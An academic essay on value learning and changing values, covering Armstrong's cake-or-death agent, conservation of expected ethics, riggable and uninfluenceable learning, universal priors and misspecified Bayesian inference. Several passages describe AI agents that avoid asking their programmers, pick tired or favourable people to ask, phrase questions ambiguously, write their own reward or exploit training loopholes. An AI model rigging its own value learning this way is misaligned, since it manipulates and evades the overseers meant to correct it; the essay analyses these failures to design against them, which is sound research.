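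He adapts a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard into an example where an artificial agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers before choosing. Their answer would make it certain which function is correct, and it would then act accordingly.

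In the naive version, the agent scores its future actions with its present probabilities. If it asks, there is a 0.5 chance that it will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a 0.5 chance that it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. The same error would have led the school-leaver to refuse a free summer of practice. If the agent instead scores each future with the probabilities it will have by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

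Armstrong notes that the error is easy to make unknowingly, and he thinks Dewey's 2011 paper mixes the two ways of scoring. An agent that scores correctly is much better off. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theorem that free information can't hurt, so that it covers an agent who refines her own values.

Even with correct scoring, an agent can have a reason to avoid an answer. In Armstrong's sophisticated version, the agent has worked out that its programmers would say "cake". If it asks, it will become certain that "cake" is right and bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each, and three deaths are worth 1.5. So it again declines to ask, and kills three people even though it knows what the answer would have been.

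The agent can also have the opposite incentive. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then want to hear "cake", and would give up anything less than 1.5 units of utility to make sure that somebody said it. Armstrong notes that a clever agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or phrase the question ambiguously. People also give different answers to cases that are formally very similar, such as diverting a runaway train towards one person and pushing that person in front of it. An agent that had to generalise from simple examples could pick the version that led to the conclusion it wanted.

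### Conservation of expected ethics

The sophisticated agent treats an answer that it can foresee as if it were still unknown. The walker would never do this with the weather. If she knew that the forecast was going to predict rain, and she trusted it, she would take her umbrella without waiting to hear it. Armstrong applies to values the same rule that the school-leaver's credence in utilitarianism had to obey. For every candidate u and every action a,

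expected P(u is correct) after a = P(u is correct) now.

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn under this condition. In the naive example, asking moves the probability of the cake function from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the two are equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. The condition rules out the sophisticated example, in which asking is sure to move the probability from 0.5 to 1. An agent that met the condition and could foresee the answer "cake" would already give the cake function a probability of 1, so it would bake the cake whether or not it asked and would gain nothing by not asking. In a comment on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), Ryan Carey notes that the condition is roughly what the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had earlier called Weak Desire Reflection.

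The condition fails when a statement mixes fact and value. Suppose the agent has two options, and can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It will learn which is which before it acts. If it gives each option an even chance of being the moral one, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source first tells it that the moral option is the hard one, it will make one of that, for a value of 1, so it would rather not hear the statement.

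An agent that blocks its ears hasn't broken the condition. The case treats cake and death symmetrically, so hearing the statement leaves each candidate at a probability of 0.5 until the agent knows which option is hard. But the statement does change what the agent will conclude from a further fact. If death turns out to be easy, an agent that listened will give the death function a probability of 0, while one that blocked its ears will still give it 0.5.

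Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact f:

expected P(u is correct, given f) after a = P(u is correct, given f) now.

If listening would lead the agent to reject the death function whenever death is easy, the agent must now also reject that function in those cases without listening. It makes one unit of the hard option either way, so it has no reason to avoid listening.

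Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition in general, and he suspects that the condition may have to cover fewer facts. For example, suppose f is the fact that the agent ends up causing deaths. In the ordinary case, where the agent can't foresee the answer, an agent that asked and then caused deaths must have heard "death", so it gives the death function a probability of 1. An agent that caused deaths without asking still gives it 0.5. An agent that learns properly and acts on what it learns will therefore break the condition if f can result from its own actions. The condition is reasonable only for facts that the agent's actions can't affect, such as how hard it is to bake a cake.

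Even an agent that met both conditions would seek evidence about its values only when that evidence could improve its decisions. Designers might want it to seek more, at least early on, and Armstrong considers adding a preference for learning. But that would bring back the original problem in another form, because an agent that prefers being sure of its values has a reason to avoid anyone who might make it unsure again.

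### What the probability axioms guarantee

Dewey had claimed, in a footnote, that a value learner can't set out to make a candidate more probable as long as its evidence model obeys the axioms of probability. That would make Armstrong's conditions unnecessary. For any one action a, the axioms do guarantee that

P(U | past, a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × P(U | h).

The probability of U once the agent has chosen a is the average of U's probabilities after all the histories that could follow, but this equation applies to each action separately. In the sophisticated example, the cake function has a probability of 1 given that the agent asks and 0.5 given that it doesn't. Both numbers come from proper probability distributions. If the agent were equally likely to ask or not, its overall probability for the cake function would be 0.75, which would break no axiom of probability.

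To get Dewey's conclusion, the modeller must also assume that the evidence model gives P(U | past, a) the same value for every action a, so that the agent's choice of action is no evidence about which candidate is correct. This assumption is natural if the correct utility function is a settled fact that the agent is investigating, but a modeller who specifies P(U | h) separately for each history can easily violate it.

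*Value learners & wireheading* is also cautious about Dewey's claim. It suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would raise its expected utility by pressing a magic button that could rewrite people's brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to sort pictures.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions in 2020. Their main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent. The evidence model treats the answer as correct whichever parent she asks. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and will give her 10, while the doctor's will give her only 1. Whether she can manipulate this process depends on what she believes about her parents.

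| What the child believes | Result of asking her mother | Result of asking her father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

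For each complete history, the reward functions are averaged using the probabilities that the evidence model gives them. The results are then averaged over all the histories that a policy might lead to. A process is unriggable if every policy gives the same final average, whatever has happened so far, and riggable otherwise. Unriggability is close to conservation of expected ethics. In the last row of the table, the child picks her reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so she will ask her mother.

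A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σₑ P(R | e) × P(e | h).

Here R is a reward function and e is a possible environment, such as one in which both parents would say "doctor". When the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals which environment the child is in. When their answers are separate coin tosses, in one possible environment her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". Asking her mother would then make the banker function certain, and asking her father would make the doctor function certain, so no fixed value of P(R | e) for that environment can match both results.

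An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with the aim of winning for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the aims, so that its aim will be for the other side to win. Swapping leaves the chance of each aim at 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will swap. If the coin lands heads, the program's aim depends on whether it swapped, so the process fails Armstrong's stronger condition, uninfluenceability.

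Riggable learning can be worse, because the agent may give up reward to steer it. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother lowers her reward by 1 on both reward functions. Asking her mother still gives her 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking her father, so she asks her mother. She ends up worse off on both functions than if she had skipped asking her mother and otherwise done the same things. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another on every reward function it might learn. With any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions will lead the agent to choose such a policy.

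They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with the money and the stethoscope on opposite sides of the starting square and each step reducing the reward by 0.1. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 because it was still formally undecided. By the doctor function, which it was certain to learn if it asked, this was worth −0.1, and going straight to the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9. The grid has only twelve squares and the researchers designed it to show the problem, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real systems behave like this. It does show that an agent can find the loophole through ordinary trial-and-error training.

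Their main theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, if the modeller allows for enough possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. An unriggable process can therefore be matched by one that learns a fact, but the fact can be peculiar. For the child whose parents answer by separate coin tosses, Armstrong and colleagues construct an equivalent process in which, if both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. This function was not among the child's original candidates, which the construction replaces.

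### Whether there is a fact to learn

The school-leaver can describe her development as learning if what she learns doesn't depend on what she does. Self-discovery meets this condition. If u1 was hers all along, she can find that out through a summer of practice or a long talk with a friend, just as she would get the same answer from either of two parents who agree.

A change of taste may not meet this condition. Suppose she knows that a summer orchestra course will leave her preferring music and a summer mathematics camp will leave her preferring mathematics, and she treats whichever preference she has in September as correct. The only mathematics place still open is worth 4 by u2, while the music place is worth 10 by u1. Under her evidence model, she then has a reason to choose the orchestra course, because a preference for music will be easier to satisfy. That may be a reasonable choice,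 since people do choose their surroundings partly for who they will become. But she isn't finding anything out, because she already knows how each summer will change her preferences.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the numbers in her mixture utility alone whether the evidence model behind it is riggable, so the modeller has to look at the evidence model itself.

There is a fixed fact even here about how she would respond to each kind of summer, and she can learn it. But she might have all three dispositions at once, so that she would come to love music if she practised, mathematics if she went to the camp, and nursing if she worked on a ward. Those facts don't determine which of the three is her correct utility function, just as what each parent would say doesn't determine which career is right for the child.

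Armstrong and colleagues make any process uninfluenceable by setting its answer to what it would have been under some default policy. They compare three instructions to an agent. "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is safe, because the agent can't change the past. "Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" gives the agent a reason to write its own. "Maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if we had never turned you on" is safe, because what the agent writes is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The method requires the modeller to define the default and the evidence rigorously in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

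An obvious default for an artificial agent learning what its programmers want is one in which it never interferes with them. The school-leaver has no such default, because she can't step out of her own life to see what she would have wanted without it. She could stipulate that her correct values are the ones she would form during a year on the general course. Her other choices then couldn't change which values are correct, but if she could only have come to love nursing by spending time on a ward, that love would never count.

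## Judging the objection that new values lie outside the prior

A school-leaver who starts with only u1 and u2 can spend years learning about herself and never conclude that nursing matters most to her. Critics think the fault lies in the model and not just in her list. Their argument has three premises:

1. The modeller fixes the candidate set before any learning.
2. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.
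3. An agent sometimes comes to hold a value that she could not have stated in her earlier concepts.

If all three are true, some agents will come to hold values to which the model never gives any probability.

The modeller fixes the set by definition, and a utility function with a probability of zero stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability to get the new one. Observing something that the agent had given a probability of zero doesn't help, because the rule then requires her to divide by zero and she gets no answer. Dewey's formula works with any rule, so the modeller could instead write one that gives u3 a probability of 0.9 after six months on a ward. But u3 would then have been in the candidate set all along, and somebody must have thought of it in advance. The argument therefore depends on the claim about concepts.

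### What the missing candidate costs

Suppose that by September the school-leaver gives u1 a probability of q and u2 a probability of 1 − q. The music place is then worth 10q, the mathematics place 10(1 − q), the general course 6 and the nursing year 0. She will never choose nursing, whatever q is, so in June the nursing option is worth 0 to her and she should sell it for a penny.

Suppose she really has a 0.1 chance of coming to hold u3 and a 0.45 chance of coming to hold each of the other two, and all three utility functions are measured on the same scale.

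| Options open in September | Best if u1 (0.45) | Best if u2 (0.45) | Best if u3 (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, mathematics, general course | 10 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| All four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The nursing option is worth 0.8, so she should pay a deposit of 0.5 to keep it, but she will refuse because her list has only two candidates.

She will also see no point in learning about nursing, since nothing she learns can lead her to choose it. She won't give up anything for an afternoon on a ward unless it would tell her something about music or mathematics. She therefore has less reason to seek the experiences most likely to reveal the gap in her list.

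### Describing a change and preparing for one

Once she has become a nurse, a modeller can easily describe what happened by adding u3 to the set, giving it a small prior and picking an evidence model under which all her choices were reasonable. He could do the same for any life, because one available utility function gives 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. Describing her life afterwards therefore gives the model little support.

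Preparing for the change is harder, because somebody has to write down the candidates, the prior and the evidence model in June, while they can still affect what she does. *Ah Motiva 2*, a 2025 essay by Benson-Tilsen, starts from a similar requirement. People who design a highly capable artificial mind want to determine its ultimate effects, so they need a notion of values that lets them specify those effects before the mind has finished growing.

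The objection is much stronger against using the model as a guide than against using it as a description, and how well the replies answer it also depends on the use.

### New concepts and old values

A small example illustrates Benson-Tilsen's argument from language, that new understanding changes which possible worlds an agent can describe and so which values she can have. Suppose that in June the school-leaver's concepts divide hospital cases into recoveries, worth 1, and deaths, worth 0. On the ward, she learns to see the difference between dying frightened and dying at peace. Her old scores don't determine how she should score these. She could give both 0. If they are equally common, she could also give dying frightened −1 and dying at peace 1, so that a death still averages 0. Both options are consistent with her old scores, but only the second gives her a reason to sit with a dying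 patient.

She might refuse to choose, and act on her new understanding only where its meaning in her old terms is clear. Benson-Tilsen takes this possibility seriously but thinks that fully absorbing the new understanding would shift her values, while keeping it separate would leave her relying on advice she can't check, like someone who hires an expert without knowing whether the expert shares her aims. An agent who gains a lot of new understanding therefore has to accept either some drift in her values or some conflict.

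A new value can also come from something the agent already had. In an example from *Ah Motiva 2*, a person concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She had always had the voice but hadn't thought of it as an instrument. By seeing it as one, she gives it a new purpose and acquires a new value.

The essay's other main example is someone who values parliamentary government. She wants people to settle public questions by debate, negotiation and voting, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. This is a process value, a value about how to make decisions. It doesn't determine whether the budget should rise or which acts should be crimes. One could work out a ranking of possible worlds afterwards, from what the parliament decided. Doing so beforehand would require a language for describing those worlds, and perhaps a full simulation of the debates. She is clear about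 what she values, but nobody can write it down now as a list of outcomes with numbers.

### Things the agent has no attitude to yet

The examples so far involve a particular insight. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a conversation between Nora Ammann and Mateusz Bagiński, the case for new values rests on the more ordinary observation that people keep encountering things they have never had to evaluate.

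One speaker accepts that a person might reach a set of concepts that lasts until she dies. The set wouldn't have to be complete, as long as it could handle whatever she later encountered. The third premise is therefore true of some agents and false of others, depending on how long they live and how fast their surroundings change. The speaker wonders, for instance, whether people in the twenty-first century go through more upheavals of this sort than people did in the eighteenth. The speaker also asks whether, if such upheavals are common, we should expect agents to work hard to avoid them. The dialogue leaves that question open, but a person who did so might seem to have settled values only because she had avoided whatever would unsettle them.

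The same dialogue contains a more radical suggestion, that beliefs and values are the same type of thing and every change in one is a change in the other, though often too small to show in behaviour. If so, beliefs and desires would be only approximately separable even in the umbrella example. But a change that never shows in behaviour doesn't affect anyone's predictions or advice, so a modeller could usually ignore it.

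### Experiences that change the person

L. A. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say they love their new lives but can't explain why to a human. You can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one will change what you want. Your friends' enthusiasm may show only that vampires enjoy their lives.

This example is often cited in support of the objection, but it doesn't quite show that a value is missing from the list. You can write down a candidate utility function on which life as a vampire is worth 10, just as Pettigrew's prospective parent could for parenthood. But you have no way to judge from the inside how good that life would be, and no settled view on whether your later preferences should count for more than your present ones. Paul suggests that people can make such choices to discover who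 they will become. That gives the school-leaver a reason to try nursing without knowing what she would value in it, if she already cares about making such discoveries.

Agnes Callard's aspirants have a little more to guide them. *Aspiration* (2018) considers students who take a music appreciation class because they want to come to love music that now bores them. Their full reason for listening is a value they don't yet have. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. Part of the reason, such as admiration for the teacher, appeals to the student as she is now, and she will understand the other part only when she has changed. Until then, she regards her boredom as a shortcoming.

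A modeller can represent this student by giving a small probability to a candidate utility function that scores the music highly, and letting that probability rise as the class goes on. The numbers might fit her behaviour well, but the model treats the new value as something she discovers, whereas Callard thinks she achieves it by her own efforts. Aspiration is still a weaker counterexample to the model than it looks, because the student has an inkling of the value she is after and so will turn up to class and pay to keep her place. The same would be true of a school-leaver who volunteers on a ward because a nurse once impressed her. The option value is exactly 0 only for someone with no inkling at all, who perhaps took the job for the money.

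### How well people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 20-year-olds with the recollections of 30-year-olds, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

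Critics have doubted whether this is an illusion. People may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers compared the recollections with a survey that had followed the same adults for about ten years, but only for personality. There is also a statistical problem. Suppose the school-leaver thinks her interest in music is as likely to rise by two points as to fall by two. Her best single prediction is no change, even though she is certain that her interest will change. If participants answered this way, they may have foreseen the size of the change correctly.

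The study is also weaker evidence about new values than it first seems, because participants rated the importance of values on a fixed list, such as success and security, and couldn't report one that was missing. At most, the results show that people underestimate how likely they are to move between values they can already name. A wider prior over the same candidates would correct that. It wouldn't help someone who comes to care about something she had no word for, and the study can't show how common such people are.

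### Listing every computable utility function

Supporters of the model can reply that two candidates were simply too few, and that the modeller should include every utility function a computer program could calculate. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised a prior for predicting data that can be adapted to this purpose. The modeller picks a programming language in which programs are strings of 0s and 1s and no complete program is the beginning of another. A program n digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the prior probability of a utility function is the total weight of all the programs that calculate it:

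P(U) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ, adding up over the programs for U.

The modeller then scales these numbers so that they add up to 1. The result is a universal prior, which favours shorter programs but gives every computable utility function some probability. Suppose that u3 needs a program ten digits longer than u1 does. If we count only the shortest program for each, u3 starts out about 1,000 times less probable than u1. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely under u3 as under u1, would make the two equally probable.

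This works well as a description. Suppose each utility function takes as input the agent's complete interaction history, in the finest detail she can observe. A frightened death and a peaceful one look and sound different, so some program can distinguish them long before she has words for the difference. The set therefore included from the start every finite pattern of preferences she could ever base on her observations, even those she could not yet state and the modeller never stated. The third premise is then no longer a problem.

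However, complete histories leave out what the agent never observes. Suppose one of her patients recovers after she has moved to another town. A function of her own history can reward signs that the patient will recover, but not the recovery itself. The modeller could use whole possible worlds as inputs instead, but he would have to describe them, and any description uses some set of concepts. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses what happens when those concepts change. In an ontological crisis, an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one and finds that its utility function, which was defined over the old model's states, no longer has the right inputs. De Blanc looks for ways to match the new states to the old ones so that the utilities can carry over. With a simple matching, a frightened death and a peaceful one would both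 correspond to "death" and both get 0. This would preserve the school-leaver's old values but wouldn't give her the new one.

The choice of programming language matters too. A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is added, so a function's total weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of roughly 2ᶜ, where c is the translator's length in digits. In weather prediction, enough data will eventually outweigh this difference. Data about values may not, because they affect the probabilities only through the evidence model. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's account with reversed signs fits the school-leaver's behaviour perfectly and needs a program only a few digits longer. The universal prior therefore gives a substantial probability to the exact opposite of every candidate, and her behaviour may never lower that probability.

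Scale is also a problem. A short program can output a gigantic number, such as ten to the power of a billion, and weights of 2⁻ⁿ shrink far too slowly to cancel numbers like this. An option may therefore have no well-defined average utility. The modeller can avoid this by restricting every utility to a range from 0 to 1, but then he has to defend that range as a common scale for infinitely many functions he has never looked at.

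No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and even a good approximation would be little help to the school-leaver in June. It would assign some probability to nursing being what she values most, but also to counting gravel. This would give her a reason to keep both options open, without taking into account anything she knows about people.

### Naming a process instead of a value

The school-leaver can also list a value without knowing what it is, by describing it as "whatever I would care about after ten years of careful thought". This is a definite description, like "the 1000th digit of π", which she can use without knowing which digit it is. Someone who values parliamentary government already has a value of this kind.

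Such a value can last only if the process can cope with what is new. *Ah Motiva 2* describes a hypothetical parliament that can't understand a new technology. The parliament goes on debating whatever its members bring to it, while power moves to people who understand the technology and have no reason to obey the parliament. Suppressing the technology would be hard too, because the police would have to understand it to recognise it. The school-leaver's ten years of thought could fail in the same way. A religious conversion in the third year might convince her that careful thought is the wrong way to find out what matters. The value she then held would not be the output of the process she named, but the model would still treat that output as correct.

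*Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a researcher's page of short online posts, arrives at a similar proposal from a different problem. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy she would have chosen before she learned her current situation. Ngo finds it odd that she should return to near-total ignorance but keep her present utility function, because if she no longer knows who she is, it is unclear how she knows what she cares about. He considers letting the earlier agent choose both a policy and an algorithm, V, that turns whatever she later knows into a utility function.

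He soon revised this because the earlier agent needs some basis for choosing V. She must already have preferences, including preferences about how her values should develop. The same applies to the school-leaver, who can let a process decide what she values only if she already cares about that process. The proposal therefore still relies on fixed values, but at an earlier step.

A commenter replying to Ngo, not Ngo himself, objects that a rule fixed at the start hides how values form. The commenter argues that once V has been chosen, its outputs are just another kind of observation, so the theory is the same as before. The theory suits an agent whose values are already settled, but not one who forms them gradually as her concepts change. V could be something as general as running a copy of the agent that thinks about ethics, but then everything of interest about how her values form would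 happen inside V, which the theory does not explain.

Ngo can fairly answer that every model leaves out some of the underlying mechanism. The walker with the umbrella can use a 0.5 chance of rain without knowing any meteorology. But she got that figure from a record of clouds and rain, and the school-leaver has no record of what ten years of thought would lead her to value. "Whatever I would care about" doesn't rank her four options until she forecasts what she would care about. To make that forecast, she needs a list of possible answers, and nursing may be missing from that list too. Naming a process therefore guides the agent mainly when she can run it, or consult people who have been through something similar, before she has to choose.

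The discussion also raises a worry about averaging over values that one might come to hold. If the school-leaver gives a probability of 0.01 to a value on which collecting stamps is worth 10,000, stamps have an average utility of 100 and outweigh everything else. The commenter thinks such an agent will end up serving whichever possible value is easiest to satisfy on a large scale. Ngo replies that agents should accept some bargains of this kind. Suppose an agent who wants lollipops commits to helping an agent who wants paperclips if paperclips turn out to be easy to make, in return for the same help if lollipops do, and neither yet knows which will be easy. It is then reasonable for the paperclip agent to help make lollipops if those turn out to be the easy ones. Ngo would still refuse to give everything to someone who wants to maximise pain merely because pain is easy to produce. That seems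 sensible, but he gives no rule for telling the two cases apart.

### Foreseeing payoffs but not their sources

If Kreps's theorem is read as covering unforeseen events, the school-leaver only has to foresee how much each option might be worth to her, not why. If each of her four options could be worth any whole number from 0 to 10, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 candidate utility functions. One of them is u3, with values 0, 0, 2, 10, so she can list u3 without having the concept of a peaceful death.

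For a fixed set of options, this answers the third premise more simply than the universal prior does. But if she has no idea where the payoffs come from, she will find it hard to assign them probabilities. If she makes all 14,641 candidates equally likely, every option has an average utility of 5, so the probabilities no longer reflect anything she knows about her love of music. Keeping three options open is worth about 7.73, and keeping all four open is worth about 8.27. The nursing option is now worth 0.54, which is better than 0, but any other fourth option would get the same figure, however unpromising it was.

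She can do better by using what she knows about music and mathematics and saving the wide spread for nursing. She might look at how often her friends' older brothers and sisters ended up in careers they had once dismissed. That is a reasonable way to decide how much flexibility to pay for. (A catch-all hypothesis, which says only that the right value is not on the list, develops the same idea.)

But it leaves her without an evidence model. If she finds herself thinking about a patient on the way home after a week on the ward, she can't tell whether that should raise the probability of 0, 0, 2, 10. Somebody who knew what nurses come to care about could tell her, but she can't work it out from the four numbers alone. She also can't use them to value anything new. If the hospital cancels the nursing year and a hospice offers her a job instead, she can't work out what the job might be worth,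 because she never foresaw what about nursing would matter to her.

### Old values applied to new facts

Perhaps the school-leaver never acquired a new value. She may always have cared about relieving suffering, and learned on the ward that nurses relieve a great deal of it and that she was good at the work. If so, her change was the same kind as the walker's, and the modeller's only mistake was to attach utilities to careers instead of to the ends they serve. A candidate utility function defined over suffering relieved would have ranked nursing highly as soon as she learned these facts.

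This must be true of many changes that feel profound, and it suggests a rough test. Suppose that in June somebody had given her a full and accurate account of ward work. If she would have wanted to be a nurse as soon as she understood it, she was probably applying an old value. If she would have understood it and still rated nursing at 0, the months on the ward did more than inform her. The test helps least with the experiences that interest Paul, because the missing facts include what the work is like, which no written account can convey.

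Old values can also be too vague to determine whether a later judgment applies them or extends them. "Relieve suffering" might or might not cover a dying man who is in no pain but wants someone to sit with him. In June, people could have foreseen the school-leaver deciding either way, but nothing she valued then made one decision correct. The person who took up singing raises the same difficulty. If we say she always valued using her gifts, we could by the same reasoning say she always valued whatever else she might have decided her voice was for.

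Defenders can make the old value abstract enough to fit every change. The commenter who replied to Ngo considers the extreme version, in which a person has only ever wanted to maximise some unknown quantity, U, and values dogs and apples only as ways to get more of it. The commenter rejects this as a picture of how real agents work. This version also has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's constant demand for "euphoria". A description that would fit any change she might have made doesn't help her in June, because it gives her no reason to expect one change more than another.

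### New to her or new to everyone

The third premise is about the agent's own concepts, but someone else can help her write the model. A careers adviser who has talked to hundreds of nurses may know exactly what people come to value on a ward, so he can put u3 on the list in June. If one in ten similar students who tried ward work came to care about it most, he can give u3 a probability of 0.1. He can also tell her that thinking about patients on the way home is an early sign. She can then pay 0.5 for the deposit without understanding what she might come to value, as she might take a medicine without understanding its chemistry.

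Paul would still say that someone who decides like this is alienated from her own choice. But the complaint that the model can't guide her no longer holds, because her adviser had a concept of the value even though she didn't. In most of the standard examples, such as becoming a parent, a nurse or a music lover, other people have already gone through the change and can describe what changed for them, at least well enough for somebody to count how often it happens.

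Nobody can predict that someone will come to hold a value that is new to everyone. An adviser in 1750 could have told a young man that sailors come to love the sea, but not that he might come to care about biodiversity, because the adviser had no such concept, no earlier cases to count and no idea what the early signs would be. He could have pointed out that people had come to care about things their ancestors never mentioned, and advised the young man to keep some money and time in reserve, but he would have had no grounds for saying which options to spend them on.

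## Finding out that the right utility function is missing

If nobody can put the school-leaver's new value on the list in June, it would still help to notice later that it is missing. The posterior, meaning the candidates' probabilities after updating on the evidence, doesn't show this, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another.

### Ten Saturdays on the ward

Suppose the school-leaver can spend each free Saturday on music, mathematics, a mixture of the two, or helping on a hospital ward, and that these have the same utilities as the four places in the original table. A careers adviser watches what she picks. His evidence model makes better options more likely without making them certain:

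P(option | u) is proportional to exp(0.5 × u(option)).

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Under u1, music gets exp(5), or about 148, the mixture gets exp(3), or about 20, and the other two get 1 each. Dividing each number by the total, about 170, gives the probabilities in the first row.

| Utility function | Music | Mathematics | Mixture | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.870 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
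| u2 | 0.006 | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| u3 (not on his list) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.969 |

In fact she holds u3, and she goes to the ward ten Saturdays in a row. Each visit had the same probability, 0.006, under u1 and u2, so Bayes' rule leaves the adviser's probability for each at 0.5, where it was before he started watching her.

Bayes' rule does produce one number that could have alerted him, the overall probability of the evidence. This is the denominator in the rule, and for the ten visits it is about 5 in 10²³. But the rule uses it only to make the new probabilities add up to 1, and it doesn't appear in the posterior.

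The result would be worse if u1 gave the ward a utility of 1 instead of 0. Each visit would then have a probability of 0.0096 under u1, about 1.64 times its probability under u2. These ratios multiply, so after ten visits the odds would favour u1 by about 143 to 1. The adviser would assign a 99% probability to music mattering most to her, although she has never chosen music.

### Where the probabilities settle

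More data won't necessarily help him. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a posterior in the long run when no candidate is correct. Under certain conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on the candidates closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σₓ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

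Here p(x) is how often the agent picks option x, q(x) is the probability the candidate gives to x, and log is the natural logarithm. D is 0 if p and q match and grows as the candidate's predictions get worse.

For someone who holds u3 and chooses by the adviser's rule, D is about 4.9 for both u1 and u2. If u1 gives the ward the extra point, D for u1 falls to 4.4, so the posterior converges on u1. But even this closest candidate on the list predicts her Saturdays much worse than a forecaster who gave each of the four options a probability of 1/4, whose D would be only 1.2.

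If two candidates are equally close, the posterior may never settle, as one of Berk's examples shows. With the original u1 and u2, the adviser can assign each a probability of 0.5 for months. Then the school-leaver spends one Saturday on music, as someone with u3 occasionally will, and the odds jump to 148 to 1 in favour of u1. One Saturday of mathematics would then bring the odds back to even.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a similar case in which the only two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, heads could easily lead tails by 10, and the odds would then be about a million to one in favour of the second hypothesis, even though it is no better than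 the first.

The posterior can also fail to reach the closest candidate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended Berk's result to much larger candidate sets. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that such results need extra assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which half the points lay exactly on a flat line and the rest were scattered around it. Their candidates all wrongly assumed that the scatter was the same everywhere, but the flat line was among them and was the closest to the truth. After 100 points, the posterior still favoured complicated curves that predicted badly. In another version of the simulation, the posterior recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often this happens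 with real data.

### Choosing what to observe

The adviser only watches, but the school-leaver's choices affect what she finds out. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend Berk's result to agents like her. Her posterior moves towards the candidates that best fit the situations she has chosen most often, so a bad candidate can remain probable if she rarely chooses situations where it fits badly. One of their examples is a teacher who studies the effects of praise and criticism without realising that an unusually good or bad performance tends to precede a more ordinary one. Praise therefore seems to make students worse and criticism to make them better, and more years of teaching won't correct the impression.

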